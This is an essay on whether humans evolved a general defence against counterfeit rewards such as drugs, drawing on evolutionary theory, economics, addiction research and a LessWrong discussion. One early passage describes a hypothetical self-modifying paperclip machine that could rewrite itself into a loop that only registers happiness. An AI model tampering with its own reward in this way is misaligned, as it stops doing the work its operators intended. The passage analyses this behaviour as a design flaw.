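# Do Humans Have an Evolved General Safeguard Against Counterfeit Reward?

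## The question and the possible answers

A counterfeit reward is a reward signal that arises without the benefit it normally indicates. Addictive drugs are the usual example. Heroin acts on brain systems that also respond to food, sex and company, but it provides no nutrition, offspring or companionship. Animals that pursued counterfeit rewards would presumably have left fewer descendants than animals that did not, so one might expect natural selection to have produced some defence. It is disputed whether humans have such a defence and, if so, whether it covers counterfeit rewards in general or only certain substances.

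### An exchange on LessWrong

A short version of the dispute took place on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On 3 February 2010, a user called Psychohistorian posted "A Much Better Life?", a satire about a company that sells a simulator guaranteed to give each customer the most enjoyable life possible. The company cannot understand why so few people buy it. Some refuse even a free trial, saying they would never want to come out.

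One explanation for the refusals, from PlatypusNinja in *All of PlatypusNinja's Comments + Replies*, is that people judge a choice by the goals they have now, not the goals they would have afterwards. Suppose an engineer builds a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and the machine can rewrite its own program. It could turn itself into an endless loop that registers happiness and does nothing else. If it compares how many paperclips it would make with and without the change, it leaves its program alone. If it scores each option by how satisfied it would be after the change, it turns itself into the loop. PlatypusNinja called the second design a bug and guessed that humans who had it "have (mostly) failed to reproduce".

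A user called sark asked why evolution would arrive at a fully general solution to such bugs. In sark's view, if a substance X were addictive, natural selection would simply produce "a distaste for substance X", rather than a capacity to inspect one's own utility function (the ranking of outcomes that an agent acts on) and guard it against "counterfeit utility", a phrase from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Another user, bgrah449, answered, "Addiction still exists."

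PlatypusNinja had claimed only that most people oppose wireheading, which means getting reward by acting directly on the reward system, and offered three explanations for why the rest don't. Some people might have the bug. Others might want the feeling of happiness itself, whatever causes it, so the drug would look good by their present goals too. Some might underestimate how much a drug will change their thinking.

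Another commenter thought the history of drugs confirmed PlatypusNinja's view. People become addicted to substances such as opium that were hardly available for most of human evolution, so reproductive failure cannot have "debugged" that weakness. This argument fits sark's position better. If selection had repaired a general flaw, the repair should cover new drugs as well as old ones, so a weakness exactly where people's ancestors had no exposure would mean that protection evolves separately for each substance. Someone else objected that alcohol is old and may have exerted selection on some human groups. The commenter who had brought up opium replied that a few thousand years is a short time, but admitted that the dates came from a short search, mostly of Wikipedia.

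PlatypusNinja and sark were also addressing slightly different questions. The paperclip machine has no device for inspecting rewards. It rejects the loop, as it would a broken factory, because neither would produce many paperclips. A species could refuse counterfeit rewards in the same way, without any capacity that evolved for that purpose.

### Fitness and its stand-ins

In biology, fitness is an organism's expected contribution of genes to later generations, which is different from health or happiness. A smoker who raises four children and dies of lung cancer at seventy has lost years of life but perhaps very little fitness. A happy couple who use contraception all their lives may be in excellent health and leave no descendants. Proof that a drug harms its users today therefore does not prove that it lowered anyone's fitness in the past.

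No animal can perceive its own fitness. The effect of one meal or one mating on an animal's number of grandchildren appears years later, mixed with the effects of many other causes, too late to guide behaviour. An animal can instead have a reward signal, an internal signal that makes it repeat what it just did. Selection favours signals that respond to things that used to go together with fitness, such as sweetness, warmth, sex or the approval of others. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness (fitness that also counts the reproduction of relatives) before the twentieth century, and that the brain does not check whether an act can lead to conception before producing sexual pleasure. Humans have no inborn revulsion at condoms. This counts against a defence that would reject every reward without a reproductive benefit, although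 sex also holds couples together, so contraception does not make the reward wholly false.

A stand-in of this kind works as long as the signal's trigger and the benefit occur together. The candy bar is the standard example of a case where they don't. *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* describes the bar as matching human taste buds more strongly than any food in the hunter-gatherer environment did, while manufacturers have no equally strong incentive to make it as healthy as it is tasty. People cannot taste healthfulness directly. *Lotuses and Loot Boxes*, an essay on addictive games and snacks, treats the same mismatch as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal it stands for. Here the measure is whatever the brain's reinforcement systems promote, and the goal is fitness. The essay grants that the mismatch need not do harm, but it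 becomes more dangerous when somebody profits from increasing it.

Counterfeiting is a matter of degree. A candy bar provides calories along with an exaggerated reward signal, while cocaine provides no food. Whether a reward is counterfeit also depends on the occasion. Morphine after surgery relieves pain that no longer protects the patient, but the same dose taken for euphoria a year later has no such use.

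### Wanting, liking and addiction

Much of the brain's reward signalling involves dopamine, a chemical messenger between nerve cells. The main pathway runs from the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, through the nucleus accumbens to the frontal cortex, according to an essay on wireheading by the advocacy group BLTC Research (1999, with later additions). Roughly, dopamine released along this pathway strengthens the behaviour that led to it and makes the associated sights and places attractive. Addictive drugs raise dopamine there, cocaine by blocking its removal and opioids less directly.

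Neuroscientists separate "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the enjoyment of it, so dopamine is not simply pleasure. The two normally go together, but a person can want something without liking it, and addiction is the familiar example. The personal blog post *You misunderstand wireheading* observes that people with an addiction often keep using a drug even when they fully understand that it no longer pleases them. A user who says the drug is no longer any good, then buys it again the next day, has in a sense detected the counterfeit. A working safeguard therefore has to stop the behaviour as well as detect the false reward.

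Using a drug means only taking it, while addiction is compulsive use that continues despite harm and often despite a wish to stop. Physical dependence means that the body has adjusted to the drug and reacts when the supply ends. Regular coffee drinkers can get bad headaches when they stop, but few use coffee compulsively despite serious harm. Cocaine causes fairly mild physical withdrawal but intense craving.

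Most drug use does not lead to addiction. Slate Star Codex's *Against Rat Park* (2017) relays an argument that only about 10% of people who receive opiates for chronic pain become addicted, and that the great majority of social drinkers stay social drinkers. The pain patients took opiates for a real benefit, pain relief, at a dose a doctor chose, and most stopped when the pain improved, so the 10% figure does not measure protection against counterfeit reward. It is evidence that exposure to the drug is not enough to cause addiction, but it does not show what protected the other 90%.

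It is not obvious that drugs form a class of their own. Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, is sceptical of definitions that make addiction a purely chemical event. Drugs, video games and potato chips all stimulate the reward system, though opioids can do so more strongly. On this view, addiction occurs when a person becomes acutely aware of one part of a motivational system that normally does many things at once. If this is right, a defence that responded only to drugs would miss a good deal of counterfeit reward.

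### Four candidates and a null case

A **general safeguard** is a capacity that evolved to check whether any reward, including one that no ancestor met, brings a real benefit, and to reject the reward only if it doesn't. It would need some information about the benefit other than the reward signal itself, because a counterfeit reward such as a drug falsifies that signal. A gut that registered whether calories followed a sweet taste would check only one kind of reward, so it would not be a general safeguard.

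A **narrow aversion** is an evolved dislike of, or bad reaction to, one substance or class of substances. This is sark's "distaste for substance X". It doesn't require judging whether a reward is real. Conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal learns to avoid a taste that was followed by illness, even hours later, fits the category a little awkwardly. It can attach to a food that is new to the animal, which makes it look general, but sickness triggers it, so a drug that felt wonderful and caused no nausea would not.

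A **general brake** limits genuine and counterfeit rewards alike. Satiety is one example, because a full stomach makes people stop eating, whether the food is bread or cake. Tolerance, the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated doses, is another, but it is rather unreliable because many users respond to the weaker effect by taking more.

**Foresight** means judging a plan by its predicted effects on one's present goals. It is a general ability that people also apply to money, marriage and the weather, and it may block drug use without having evolved for that. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* describes a prediction by the futurist Greg Stock that pills would simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and would feel so much better than the real thing that research could not compete. The essay's author told him that this was possible, and for that reason resolved never to take one.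 This refusal depended on being told what the pill would do, so someone who found the same pill in an unlabelled bottle would not have had that reason to refuse it.

The null case is **no protection**. People without a safeguard could still avoid drugs, because a simple learner is drawn to what has rewarded it before. *You misunderstand wireheading* reports no compulsion to put an electrode in the writer's own brain, because that brain has never had the experience to learn from. By the same reasoning, the writer would want nothing else after one trial. A creature may also avoid wireheading because it does not know how to do it.

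In an essay, Tomasik (2014) writes that organisms can fake their reward signals and that evolution optimizes them to avoid doing so. He adds that many agents may avoid it anyway, some because they are too dumb to find the method and others because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. He calls the argument speculative. His additions weaken the case for a dedicated defence, since selection would only weakly favour one in agents that already avoid faking reward through ignorance or foresight.

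The candidates are not exclusive, and a person could have three of them at once. They do have different consequences, however.

| | General safeguard | Narrow aversion | General brake | Foresight | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a wholly new drug rejected? | Yes | Only if it shares a taste or bad effect with an old threat | No, but intake may level off | Yes, if the person can predict its effects and they conflict with present goals | No, once tried |
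| Does protection act before or after first use? | Probably after, since the check needs a sample | Before, if the cue is taste or smell; after, if it is illness | After | Mostly before | Neither; an untried drug merely has no pull |
| Does it need information from others? | No | No | No | Usually, for an unfamiliar drug | Does not apply |
| Are genuine but unfamiliar rewards also rejected? | No | Only those that share the cue, such as wholesome bitter foods | Limited, not rejected | Only if they seem to threaten present goals | No |
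| Does protection track the length of ancestral exposure? | No, or only weakly | Yes | No | No | Does not apply |

### Which observations would separate them

The most familiar facts about drugs do little to distinguish between the possible answers. A teenager who turns down heroin may have a safeguard, may have listened to a parent, or may feel no attraction to a drug they have never tried. Addiction rules out only a perfect safeguard, just as deaths from infection do not show that people lack immune systems. Most drinkers never become alcoholics, but this could be due to a safeguard, foresight, or having enough other rewards in their lives.

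Caution towards anything new could also be mistaken for a safeguard against counterfeit reward. Scientific American's *The Evolutionary Advantages of an Addictive Personality* describes people who retreat from novel and possibly risky opportunities, and others, more prone to addiction, who find them a pleasant break from routine. Attraction to novelty and risk is generally strongest in adolescence, when most substance-use disorders begin. A cautious temperament could keep someone away from cocaine for life, but it would presumably also keep them away from unfamiliar fruit and sports, so it doesn't distinguish real rewards from counterfeit ones. This is why the fourth row of the table is so important.

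Comparisons between old and new drugs bear on the last row. If populations with long exposure to a substance resist only that substance, that favours narrow aversions. If people cope better with beer than with fentanyl, that is much weaker evidence, because fentanyl is far more potent as well as far newer, and a safeguard that works against weak rewards might fail against strong ones, however old or new they are.

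To test for a general safeguard, an experiment would need subjects who had no information about the drug from others and whose ancestors had never encountered it. They would sample a new drug that caused no illness and, separately, a new food that was equally appealing at first but nourished them. If they then dropped the drug and kept the food, at doses too small for satiety or tolerance to explain the difference, none of the other candidates would readily account for the result. It would be unethical to give people a strongly addictive drug for this experiment, but it is feasible with rats. Foresight is also less of a complication with rats, since they cannot be warned about a drug such as cocaine. A positive result in rats would still leave open whether humans share the capacity.

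## What evolutionary theory predicts

Natural selection could have built a general safeguard only if counterfeit rewards recurred over many generations and lowered the fitness of the animals that pursued them. The animals also needed some evidence, independent of the reward signal, about whether what they pursued benefited them.

Natural selection could favour a defence against false rewards even if no single one recurred, provided that animals kept meeting new ones over a long period. In the same way, a succession of new germs favoured an immune system that can recognise molecules no ancestor encountered. But some false rewards don't lower fitness, such as those that take up only idle time and don't change how many descendants an animal leaves.

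Independent evidence is the hardest requirement to meet. The body destroys most immune cells that react to its own tissues, so a strong reaction from the remaining cells is evidence of something foreign. A counterfeit reward has no such mark. Heroin binds to the same receptors as the body's own opioids. If an animal could sense a sign of real benefit quickly and with little effort, that sign would probably be part of the reward signal already, since animals whose enjoyment depended on it would have done better. The remaining evidence is mostly slow, such as gaining weight, recovering from an illness or having young that survive. By the time it arrives, the animal has done hundreds of other things that might have caused it.

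The evidence that a reward brought a real benefit also differs from one reward to another. Calories reach the gut within hours, a pregnancy takes weeks to show, and an ally may not prove useful until a fight the following year. A general safeguard would need either a separate test for each kind of benefit or a common measure of fitness, which no animal has.

### When a safeguard pays

A safeguard that could tell real from false would still have to be worth its cost. Suppose that a share p of the rewards an animal meets are counterfeit. The safeguard correctly rejects a fraction h of the counterfeits and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the genuine rewards. Accepting a counterfeit costs c, a genuine reward brings a benefit b, and the upkeep of the safeguard costs k per reward met. Selection then favours the safeguard if

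p·h·c > (1 − p)·f·b + k

The left side is the harm avoided. The right side is the benefit lost through mistaken rejections, plus upkeep.

In an invented example, h is 0.8, f is 0.02, c is 10, b is 1 and k is 0. The safeguard then breaks even when p is about 0.0025, or one counterfeit in 400 rewards. At this point the animal rejects about ten genuine rewards for every counterfeit, so an observer would see mostly mistaken refusals. The safeguard still breaks even because avoiding one counterfeit is worth as much as ten genuine rewards.

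In *The smoke detector principle*, the psychiatrist Nesse (2018) explains why such behaviour can be normal. A smoke detector that misses a fire does far more harm than one that goes off whenever someone burns toast. If an animal loses CR by fleeing and CD by being caught without fleeing, and fleeing gives complete protection, then it should flee whenever the probability of danger is greater than CR/CD. In Nesse's example, an animal loses 100 calories by fleeing from a noise and 10,000 if a lion attacks it, so it should run when there is more than a 1% chance that a lion made the noise. At that threshold, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms. Nesse explains defences such as vomiting, pain and anxiety in the same way.

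The principle holds only if false alarms do little harm compared with the danger. This is clearly true when the danger is a lion, but one dose of a drug is seldom a catastrophe, and an animal that turns down food or a mate may lose a great deal. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, h is 0.8 and b is 1 throughout.

| Illustrative case | f | c | k | Break-even share of counterfeits |
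|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safeguard, as above | 0.02 | 10 | 0 | About 1 in 400 |
| With some upkeep | 0.02 | 10 | 0.01 | About 1 in 270 |
| More mistaken rejections | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | About 1 in 80 |
| Less harmful counterfeits | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | About 1 in 40 |
| More mistakes and less harm | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 9 |
| Narrow aversion | 0.0001 | 10 | 0 | About 1 in 80,000 |

A narrow aversion can evolve much more easily than a general safeguard because it makes so few mistakes. If a poisonous leaf has a taste that hardly any wholesome food shares, f is close to zero and an animal that avoids the taste loses almost no good meals. The aversion can then evolve even when the leaf is rare. But for a narrow aversion, p counts only that one leaf, so its advantage over a general safeguard is smaller when there are many different counterfeits.

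### Why animals have reward signals at all

Economists have approached the same problem by asking why evolution gave animals preferences instead of fixed instructions. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers a bandit problem, in which an animal repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it can learn only by trying them. An instruction such as "eat from the tall bushes" works only where the tall bushes are good. But if an animal gets utility in line with the offspring it can expect from each outcome, it can adapt rapidly to payoffs that no ancestor met. Robson shows that it needs no beliefs about probabilities, since a simple rule of thumb built on this utility leads to the evolutionary optimum. He also proves that, conversely, any rule that does best whatever the payoffs are must act as though it contained this utility function.

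This helps explain the weakness to drugs, because a reward signal is useful for responding to unfamiliar options, including new drugs. An animal with only fixed instructions would be safe from heroin, but it would also ignore a nutritious new berry. Robson's proof covers only utility that stems from expected offspring. Where utility no longer depends on expected offspring, the same rule of thumb leads the animal to counterfeit rewards just as efficiently.

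*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) explains why selection did not avoid the problem of counterfeit reward by making animals want offspring and nothing else. A long evolutionary history has established that food is good for an animal, which the animal could not work out in one lifetime, while the animal knows where the food is today. A built-in desire for food combines the two kinds of information. Slides with the same title (2012) present this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party sets the incentives and another acts on them. Natural selection sets the utility function and the individual chooses the action, each with only part of the information. One result in the slides is that the utility of an action need not depend only on its fitness value, so people may sacrifice offspring for other goods. If that is right, the best available design includes some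 gap between reward and fitness, and a safeguard that rejected every reward with such a gap would reject much of what selection had built in.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) also start from missing information and use it to explain temptation. Someone who understood every cause and effect would need only a desire for descendants. People lack that understanding, so it helps them to want intermediate things such as food, and to want them more when they are plainly within reach. A salad is less appealing beside a grilling steak, and cashews are hard to resist when a bowl of them is on the table. For most of human history, the smell of cooking meat was good evidence that a rich meal was available. So a person can sincerely decide against a drug at home and accept it an hour later at a party, without learning anything new about it.

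In Rayo and Becker's (2007) model, the reward signal has an upper and a lower limit, and the individual cannot perceive very small differences in it. Under these constraints, the most informative signal uses most of its range around the outcome the individual can expect to achieve, and shifts as expectations shift. People would therefore get used to good fortune. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson 2001) likewise treats utility as both hedonic (felt as pleasure) and adaptive. This kind of adaptation is a general brake because it dulls the pleasure of a bigger house as much as the pleasure of a drug.

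There is some doubt about how much of this describes real evolution. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores several ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary theorists, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. The proofs show that a utility function would be useful under stated conditions, but not that humans evolved one for that reason.

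### Addiction as a foraging rule

These economists solve for the best signal in the environment where it evolved, while Smith and Tasnádi (2007), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, let the environment change. They start from the fact that heroin imitates the body's own opioids and ask when the body normally releases them. Feeding is one such occasion. Sweet food releases an opioid in the brains of rats, and drugs that block opioid receptors make food less pleasant to people without making them less hungry. In nature, concentrated sugar occurs only in ripe fruit, honey and mother's milk, which reliably provide micronutrients such as vitamins and contain few toxins. An appetite for sugar therefore helped animals find nutrients they could not taste.

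In their model, an animal fills its gut from two foods, in amounts x and a. It dies if it gets less than a quantity N of some micronutrient. The concentrations of that nutrient in the two foods, C_x and C_a, vary unpredictably, so the best the animal can do is choose the amounts that maximise its chance of survival,

P(C_x·x + C_a·a ≥ N)

within the limits of its gut. Sweetness in the second food is a cue that C_a is likely to be high. Smith and Tasnádi prove that under fairly mild conditions the animal should then eat more of it. In a simple version of their example, every concentration from zero to 100% is equally likely in both foods when there is no cue, and the best diet gives each food half the gut. If the cue raises the average concentration in the second food from a half to two thirds, that food should fill two thirds of the gut.

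A habit forms when the animal has to choose its diet before it knows whether the cue will be present. It starts with a belief about how often the cue occurs and updates it after each meal using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose it first treats every frequency as equally likely, so it expects the cue half the time. Its estimate rises to two thirds after one sweet meal and to three quarters after a second. Each sweet meal therefore makes the food more worth choosing next time. Economists who study addiction call this property adjacent complementarity. Becker and Murphy assumed it as the basis of their 1988 theory of rational addiction, whereas Smith and Tasnádi derive it from learning. So far the habit is entirely beneficial, because the animal is correctly learning that the food is good.

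Sugar refining separates sweetness from the nutrient it used to signal. The animal now meets one sweet meal after another, none containing more of the nutrient than any other food. It keeps learning as before, so it eats more of the sweet food and becomes less likely to survive. In the simple version, the best diet is once again half sweet food and half other food, and an animal that had come to fill two thirds of its gut with sweet food would be an eighth more likely to die of deficiency. Smith and Tasnádi call a harmful addiction "a habit acquired under false pretenses". They think heroin and distilled alcohol fit the same pattern, but they urge caution about drugs that act on systems other than the opioid system.

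The result depends heavily on what the animal can observe. After each meal it learns whether the cue appeared, but never how much of the nutrient it got. An animal that felt the deficiency coming on and connected it with sweet food would break the habit. The model therefore assumes a learner without a safeguard. It explains how such a learner, though well designed, becomes addicted, but not why the safeguard is missing.

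Smith and Tasnádi describe defences against plant toxins. Animals taste bitter compounds and spit them out, or vomit when they become ill. This helps to explain why people usually smoke, snort or inject addictive drugs and rarely chew and swallow them. The defences are narrow aversions that protect the mouth and gut, and injection bypasses them. Smith and Tasnádi acknowledge the rival view that drug use may be old enough for humans to have evolved defences, but they regard the disagreement as mostly one of degree, since nobody supposes that people have had time to evolve an inborn aversion to injected heroin. They also allow that someone with the foresight to see how the habit grows might quit completely, as the only way to stop the false cues.

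### Counterfeit eggs

For comparison, some birds did evolve a defence against the counterfeit eggs that cuckoos lay. The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick hatches and pushes the other eggs out, so the hosts spend weeks raising a bird that carries none of their genes. This deception has recurred for a very long time, and when it succeeds, the hosts lose a whole brood. The hosts also have independent evidence of the deception, because they can compare the strange egg with their own.

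When biologists put model eggs in the nests of reed warblers, the birds often rejected eggs unlike their own and tended to accept good imitations. Some hosts also throw out one of their own eggs by mistake, which corresponds to f in the inequality. Dunnocks lay plain blue eggs but accept the speckled eggs of cuckoos. A common explanation is that cuckoos have not exploited dunnocks for long enough, or often enough, for a defence to spread.

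A reed warbler that rejects a poorly matched egg will still feed a cuckoo chick several times its own weight. The biologist Arnon Lotem argued in 1993 that learning to recognise chicks would be too dangerous for such a host. If a bird learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, and that brood contained a cuckoo, it would learn to accept cuckoos and reject its own young in later years. This error would make f·b enormous. Some Australian hosts of other cuckoo species do reject the chicks, so the difficulty can be overcome. On the whole, though, selection has produced tests at particular points where the evidence is good and mistakes do little harm, and the hosts have no general ability to notice that they are raising the wrong bird.

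Supernormal stimuli are artificial objects that produce a stronger response than the natural ones they resemble. In the mid-twentieth century, the zoologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant model egg rather than its own, and that herring gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. The usual explanation is that no bird ever laid an egg that size, so an unlimited preference for larger eggs did no harm. These birds evidently lack a general check on what attracts them. But giant eggs had never been a recurring threat, so the birds' failure is weak evidence about what selection can do when a threat recurs.

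### One shared defence or many separate ones

Drugs, sweets and other false rewards are more varied than cuckoo eggs, and this variety is the main theoretical reason to expect a general safeguard. Suppose an animal meets a hundred different counterfeits, each making up one in 10,000 of its rewards. With the earlier values of h and c, an aversion to any one of them would save 0.0008 per reward, which is less than its upkeep if that were 0.002. A single safeguard that worked against all of them would save 0.08 and lose about 0.03 to mistakes and upkeep. If there were instead three common counterfeits, three separate aversions would protect against them with a total upkeep of 0.006. These figures are again only illustrative, but they show that a general defence has the advantage when false rewards are numerous and individually rare.

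This advantage depends on one test detecting all hundred counterfeits. If weight loss reveals one counterfeit and neglected offspring reveal another, a safeguard needs many tests, each with its own maintenance and errors, and most of the advantage disappears.

An all-purpose ability to learn from consequences would get around this, and psychologists once thought animals had one. In the 1960s John Garcia and his colleagues tested four groups of rats, in an experiment that Smith and Tasnádi (2005) recount in an earlier draft of *A Theory of Natural Addiction*. Each group received water, a warning signal and then a punishment. Rats learned to stop drinking at the signal if a light and noise came before an electric shock, or if an unusual flavour came before nausea induced with X-rays. In the other two groups the experimenters swapped the punishments, and the rats failed to connect the flavour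 with the shock, or the light and noise with the nausea. Other researchers later replicated the results in many species, including humans.

The psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill about six hours after eating steak with béarnaise sauce and could not bear the sauce for years. He developed no aversion to the steak, his wife or the opera they had attended that night. He found out that a colleague had flu at the same time and that his wife had eaten the sauce without harm, but knowing the real cause did not remove his aversion.

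Animals can thus learn across a delay of hours, but they do so much more readily when natural selection has prepared them to make the connection. Selection is unlikely to have prepared people to connect a drug's pleasure tonight with a neglected field next autumn. The harm of a counterfeit reward is also often a missed benefit, which is much harder to notice than an attack of nausea.

Garcia's results bear on a wider dispute about whether the mind consists mainly of specialised or general mechanisms. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued for specialisation because success means different things in eating, mating and escaping from predators, so animals have no general sign of success to learn from. Critics point out that people play chess, drive cars and do many other things their ancestors never did, which suggests flexible, general abilities. Neither position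 gives much support to a general safeguard. We should expect separate defences against separate threats if Cosmides and Tooby are right, while if their critics are right, people could protect themselves from new drugs by ordinary reasoning, which would be foresight.

A safeguard could also be partly general and partly specialised. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Randy Nesse on why evolution left us so vulnerable to depression*, Nesse describes emotions as coordinated responses to situations that kept recurring. He says natural selection has "gradually and only partially differentiated" the kinds of anxiety that deal with different losses, such as injury, the end of a friendship or a partner's infidelity. He compares emotions to overlapping boughs on a tree, because they all evolved from one another. Defences against harmful substances could likewise consist of a broad wariness or disgust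 with more specific reactions built on it. Such a defence might well cover drugs our ancestors never encountered, but only if those drugs showed signs of danger.

### The debate on proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) treat addiction as one case of proxy failure, their name for Goodhart's law and similar effects. Their article, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with twenty commentaries and a reply. The title refers to Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government paid a bounty for rat tails and residents began to breed rats. John and colleagues expect pressure to drive a measure away from its goal whenever feedback is based on the measure and the system is complex enough that the measure can be raised without serving the goal.

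In their account of addiction, the goal is the organism's fitness or wellbeing, and the stand-in is the dopamine signal. Possible actions compete for the brain's limited attention and time. Because a drug raises the signal directly, drug-taking claims a growing share of both, without any part of the brain needing to intend to cheat.

John and colleagues give several reasons why a brain cannot drop the stand-in and pursue fitness directly. It cannot observe fitness or foresee all the consequences of an action, and it has to rank very different options, such as a meal and a nap, on a single scale. If this means that all rewards pass through one common signal, a general safeguard could check them all at that point. But by then the brain has reduced each reward to something like a single number, without the details a check would need.

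The article also identifies an opposing force. Selection acts on animals that use a poor measure, and should favour those that do not fall for deceptive signals. But a poor measure can survive for a long time if selection on its users is weak, or if better information takes more to obtain than it is worth. The second reason is the same trade-off as in the inequality above, where a safeguard with a high enough k never gives a net benefit.

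Even where selection does produce a defence, it may not last. In early pregnancy, mothers once used the level of a hormone to judge whether an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a substance that imitates the hormone, mothers came to require more of it, and embryos now produce huge quantities. John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a proxy treadmill. Embryos gain from the deception, so they keep evolving new versions of it. Smith and Tasnádi consider the pleasant effect of some plant toxins an accident, and say that poppies did not evolve to please people. Drug sellers, however, profit from that effect and can change a product within months. In their reply, John and colleagues discuss a commentary by Sacco that makes a similar point about the mass marketing of "super-addictive goods".

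In their account, people resist addiction mostly through self-control, along with law and social pressure, and they don't propose an evolved detector of false rewards. They also describe a case in which people choose a false signal on purpose. The sweetener aspartame tastes like sugar but has hardly any calories, and people who want to lose weight buy it for that reason. A strict safeguard against counterfeit reward would have made diet drinks unpleasant.

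In the most directly relevant commentary, *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, the psychiatrist Ainslie (2024) writes that evolution is probably "trying" to correct how easily the reward mechanism is hijacked. Any such correction, he notes, takes generations. His example is a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations. The example supports narrow aversions rather than a general safeguard, since such a gene gives no protection from cocaine.

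Ainslie also doubts that an addictive reward contains anything a safeguard could detect. Addictions depend on the same brain processes as other choices, and in his view differ from them only in their time course. People overvalue rewards that are close at hand, or feel a surge of appetite when a drug is in front of them, and their preference reverses afterwards. A stable preference for a drug would differ detectably from a normal goal only in its eventual effect on fitness. The reversal does provide some evidence independent of the reward signal, since a person who remembers last week's regret can use it as a reason to refuse today. This evidence is imperfect because people also regret large but nourishing meals, and some are content with a false reward all their lives.

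## Were drugs new to the human species?

If drugs are recent, a lack of protection against them is weak evidence about what natural selection can do, but if human ancestors took drugs for millions of years, the lack needs another explanation. Whether drugs were new depends partly on whether "drug" means a bitter leaf, the active compound in it, or a pure dose of that compound in a syringe.

### The hijack hypothesis

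In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, Nesse and Berridge (1997) argue that pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. The brain normally processes information about food or a mate before it responds with pleasure. A pure drug bypasses this processing and acts directly on old mechanisms that control emotion and behaviour. A drug that produces a positive emotion therefore falsely signals a fitness benefit. They say this signal affects wanting as well as liking.

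In Cowles Business Media's magazine article *Why Drugs Please Humans* (1998), Nesse says that drugs have been around for a long time, but without today's purity, availability and delivery. He compares the change to "a new virus that we haven't evolved defenses to yet". *Classical and novel psychoactive substances* (2013) similarly argues that fermentation, distillation and chemical purification have developed faster than the human genome could evolve defences against toxins.

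The addiction researcher Roy Wise wrote in 2000 that addiction is recent because it depends largely on fire for smoking, syringes for injecting, and corks and bottles for storing alcohol. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, quote him as the most explicit of many reviewers who write that drugs "hijack" or "usurp" the reward system. They call this view the hijack hypothesis and object that its supporters treat it as a truism. They argue that it rests on two testable claims: that repeated drug use is new, and that it brought no fitness benefit.

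### The paradox of drug reward

Nicotine, cocaine, morphine and caffeine are plant toxins that interfere with the nerve signals of animals. The best evidence that such compounds are defences comes from tobacco. *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008) describes field experiments with *Nicotiana attenuata*, a North American species. Plants genetically altered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf to herbivores as normal plants did. Other plants received jasmonic acid, a hormone that increases nicotine and other defences. Where no animals attacked, these plants produced 26% fewer seeds than untreated ones. Selection would hardly have maintained a compound that takes so many resources to make if it attracted animals that ate the leaves.

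So people go out of their way to buy a compound that evolved to punish the animals that eat it. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein call this the paradox of drug reward. They add that beginners often do find the drug punishing. Sullivan and Hagen (2002), in *Psychotropic substance-seeking*, cite a survey of 386 people in which 88% recalled unpleasant effects from their first cigarette. Dizziness was the most common, at 44%, and 23% felt nauseous.

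Humans also have good biochemical defences against plant toxins. Cytochrome P450 enzymes, which are most concentrated in the liver, alter toxins so the body can get rid of them. If our ancestors had stopped eating toxic plants, random mutations would gradually have disabled many of these enzymes, yet most people have working versions. Researchers compared mutations that change the enzymes with mutations that don't, using DNA from 93 people of varied ancestry. The ratio of the first to the second across 11 genes was 0.27, which suggests selection had been removing harmful changes.

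This is strong evidence that human ancestors ate toxic plants but much weaker evidence that they used drugs. The same enzymes process a wide range of compounds, including some the body makes. A diet of wild roots, leaves and fruit could have kept these enzymes working even if no meal noticeably affected anyone's mood.

Sullivan and Hagen argue that a reward system easily triggered by plant toxins could not have evolved among animals that constantly encountered those toxins. Plants would have exploited it, or it would have led animals to eat more of the poison. But this argument assumes that the toxins reached the brain in rewarding amounts. An animal that bites a raw tobacco leaf tastes something bitter, absorbs a little nicotine slowly, and may feel sick. If it never received a large, fast dose, its brain could be very vulnerable to one without any harm to its fitness.

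### Regulating toxins instead of rejecting them

Nesse wrote in 1994 that selection had shaped brain mechanisms to regulate eating but none specifically to regulate drug intake. The neurotoxin regulation hypothesis contradicts this. According to Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan, animals that eat plants cannot avoid toxins completely, so they limit the dose. Mammalian herbivores can keep their daily intake of a toxin below a ceiling by eating less when its concentration rises, even when the toxin is new to them. Animals also sometimes benefit from a toxin. The hypothesis is that humans inherited specialised mechanisms that adjust toxin intake according to the benefits and harms, much as the body regulates its appetite for salt.

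Hagen and colleagues base their main argument on the amounts people consume. People eat tens or hundreds of grams of sugar and starch at a meal, but they take drugs in milligrams. If drugs merely triggered a mechanism that evolved to encourage eating, Hagen and colleagues would expect users to overdose far more often. They put the lethal dose of nicotine for an adult at 30 to 60 milligrams, while a smoker absorbs 0.5 to 2 milligrams from a cigarette. Smokers also adjust how they smoke when the nicotine content changes, which keeps the level in their blood fairly constant.

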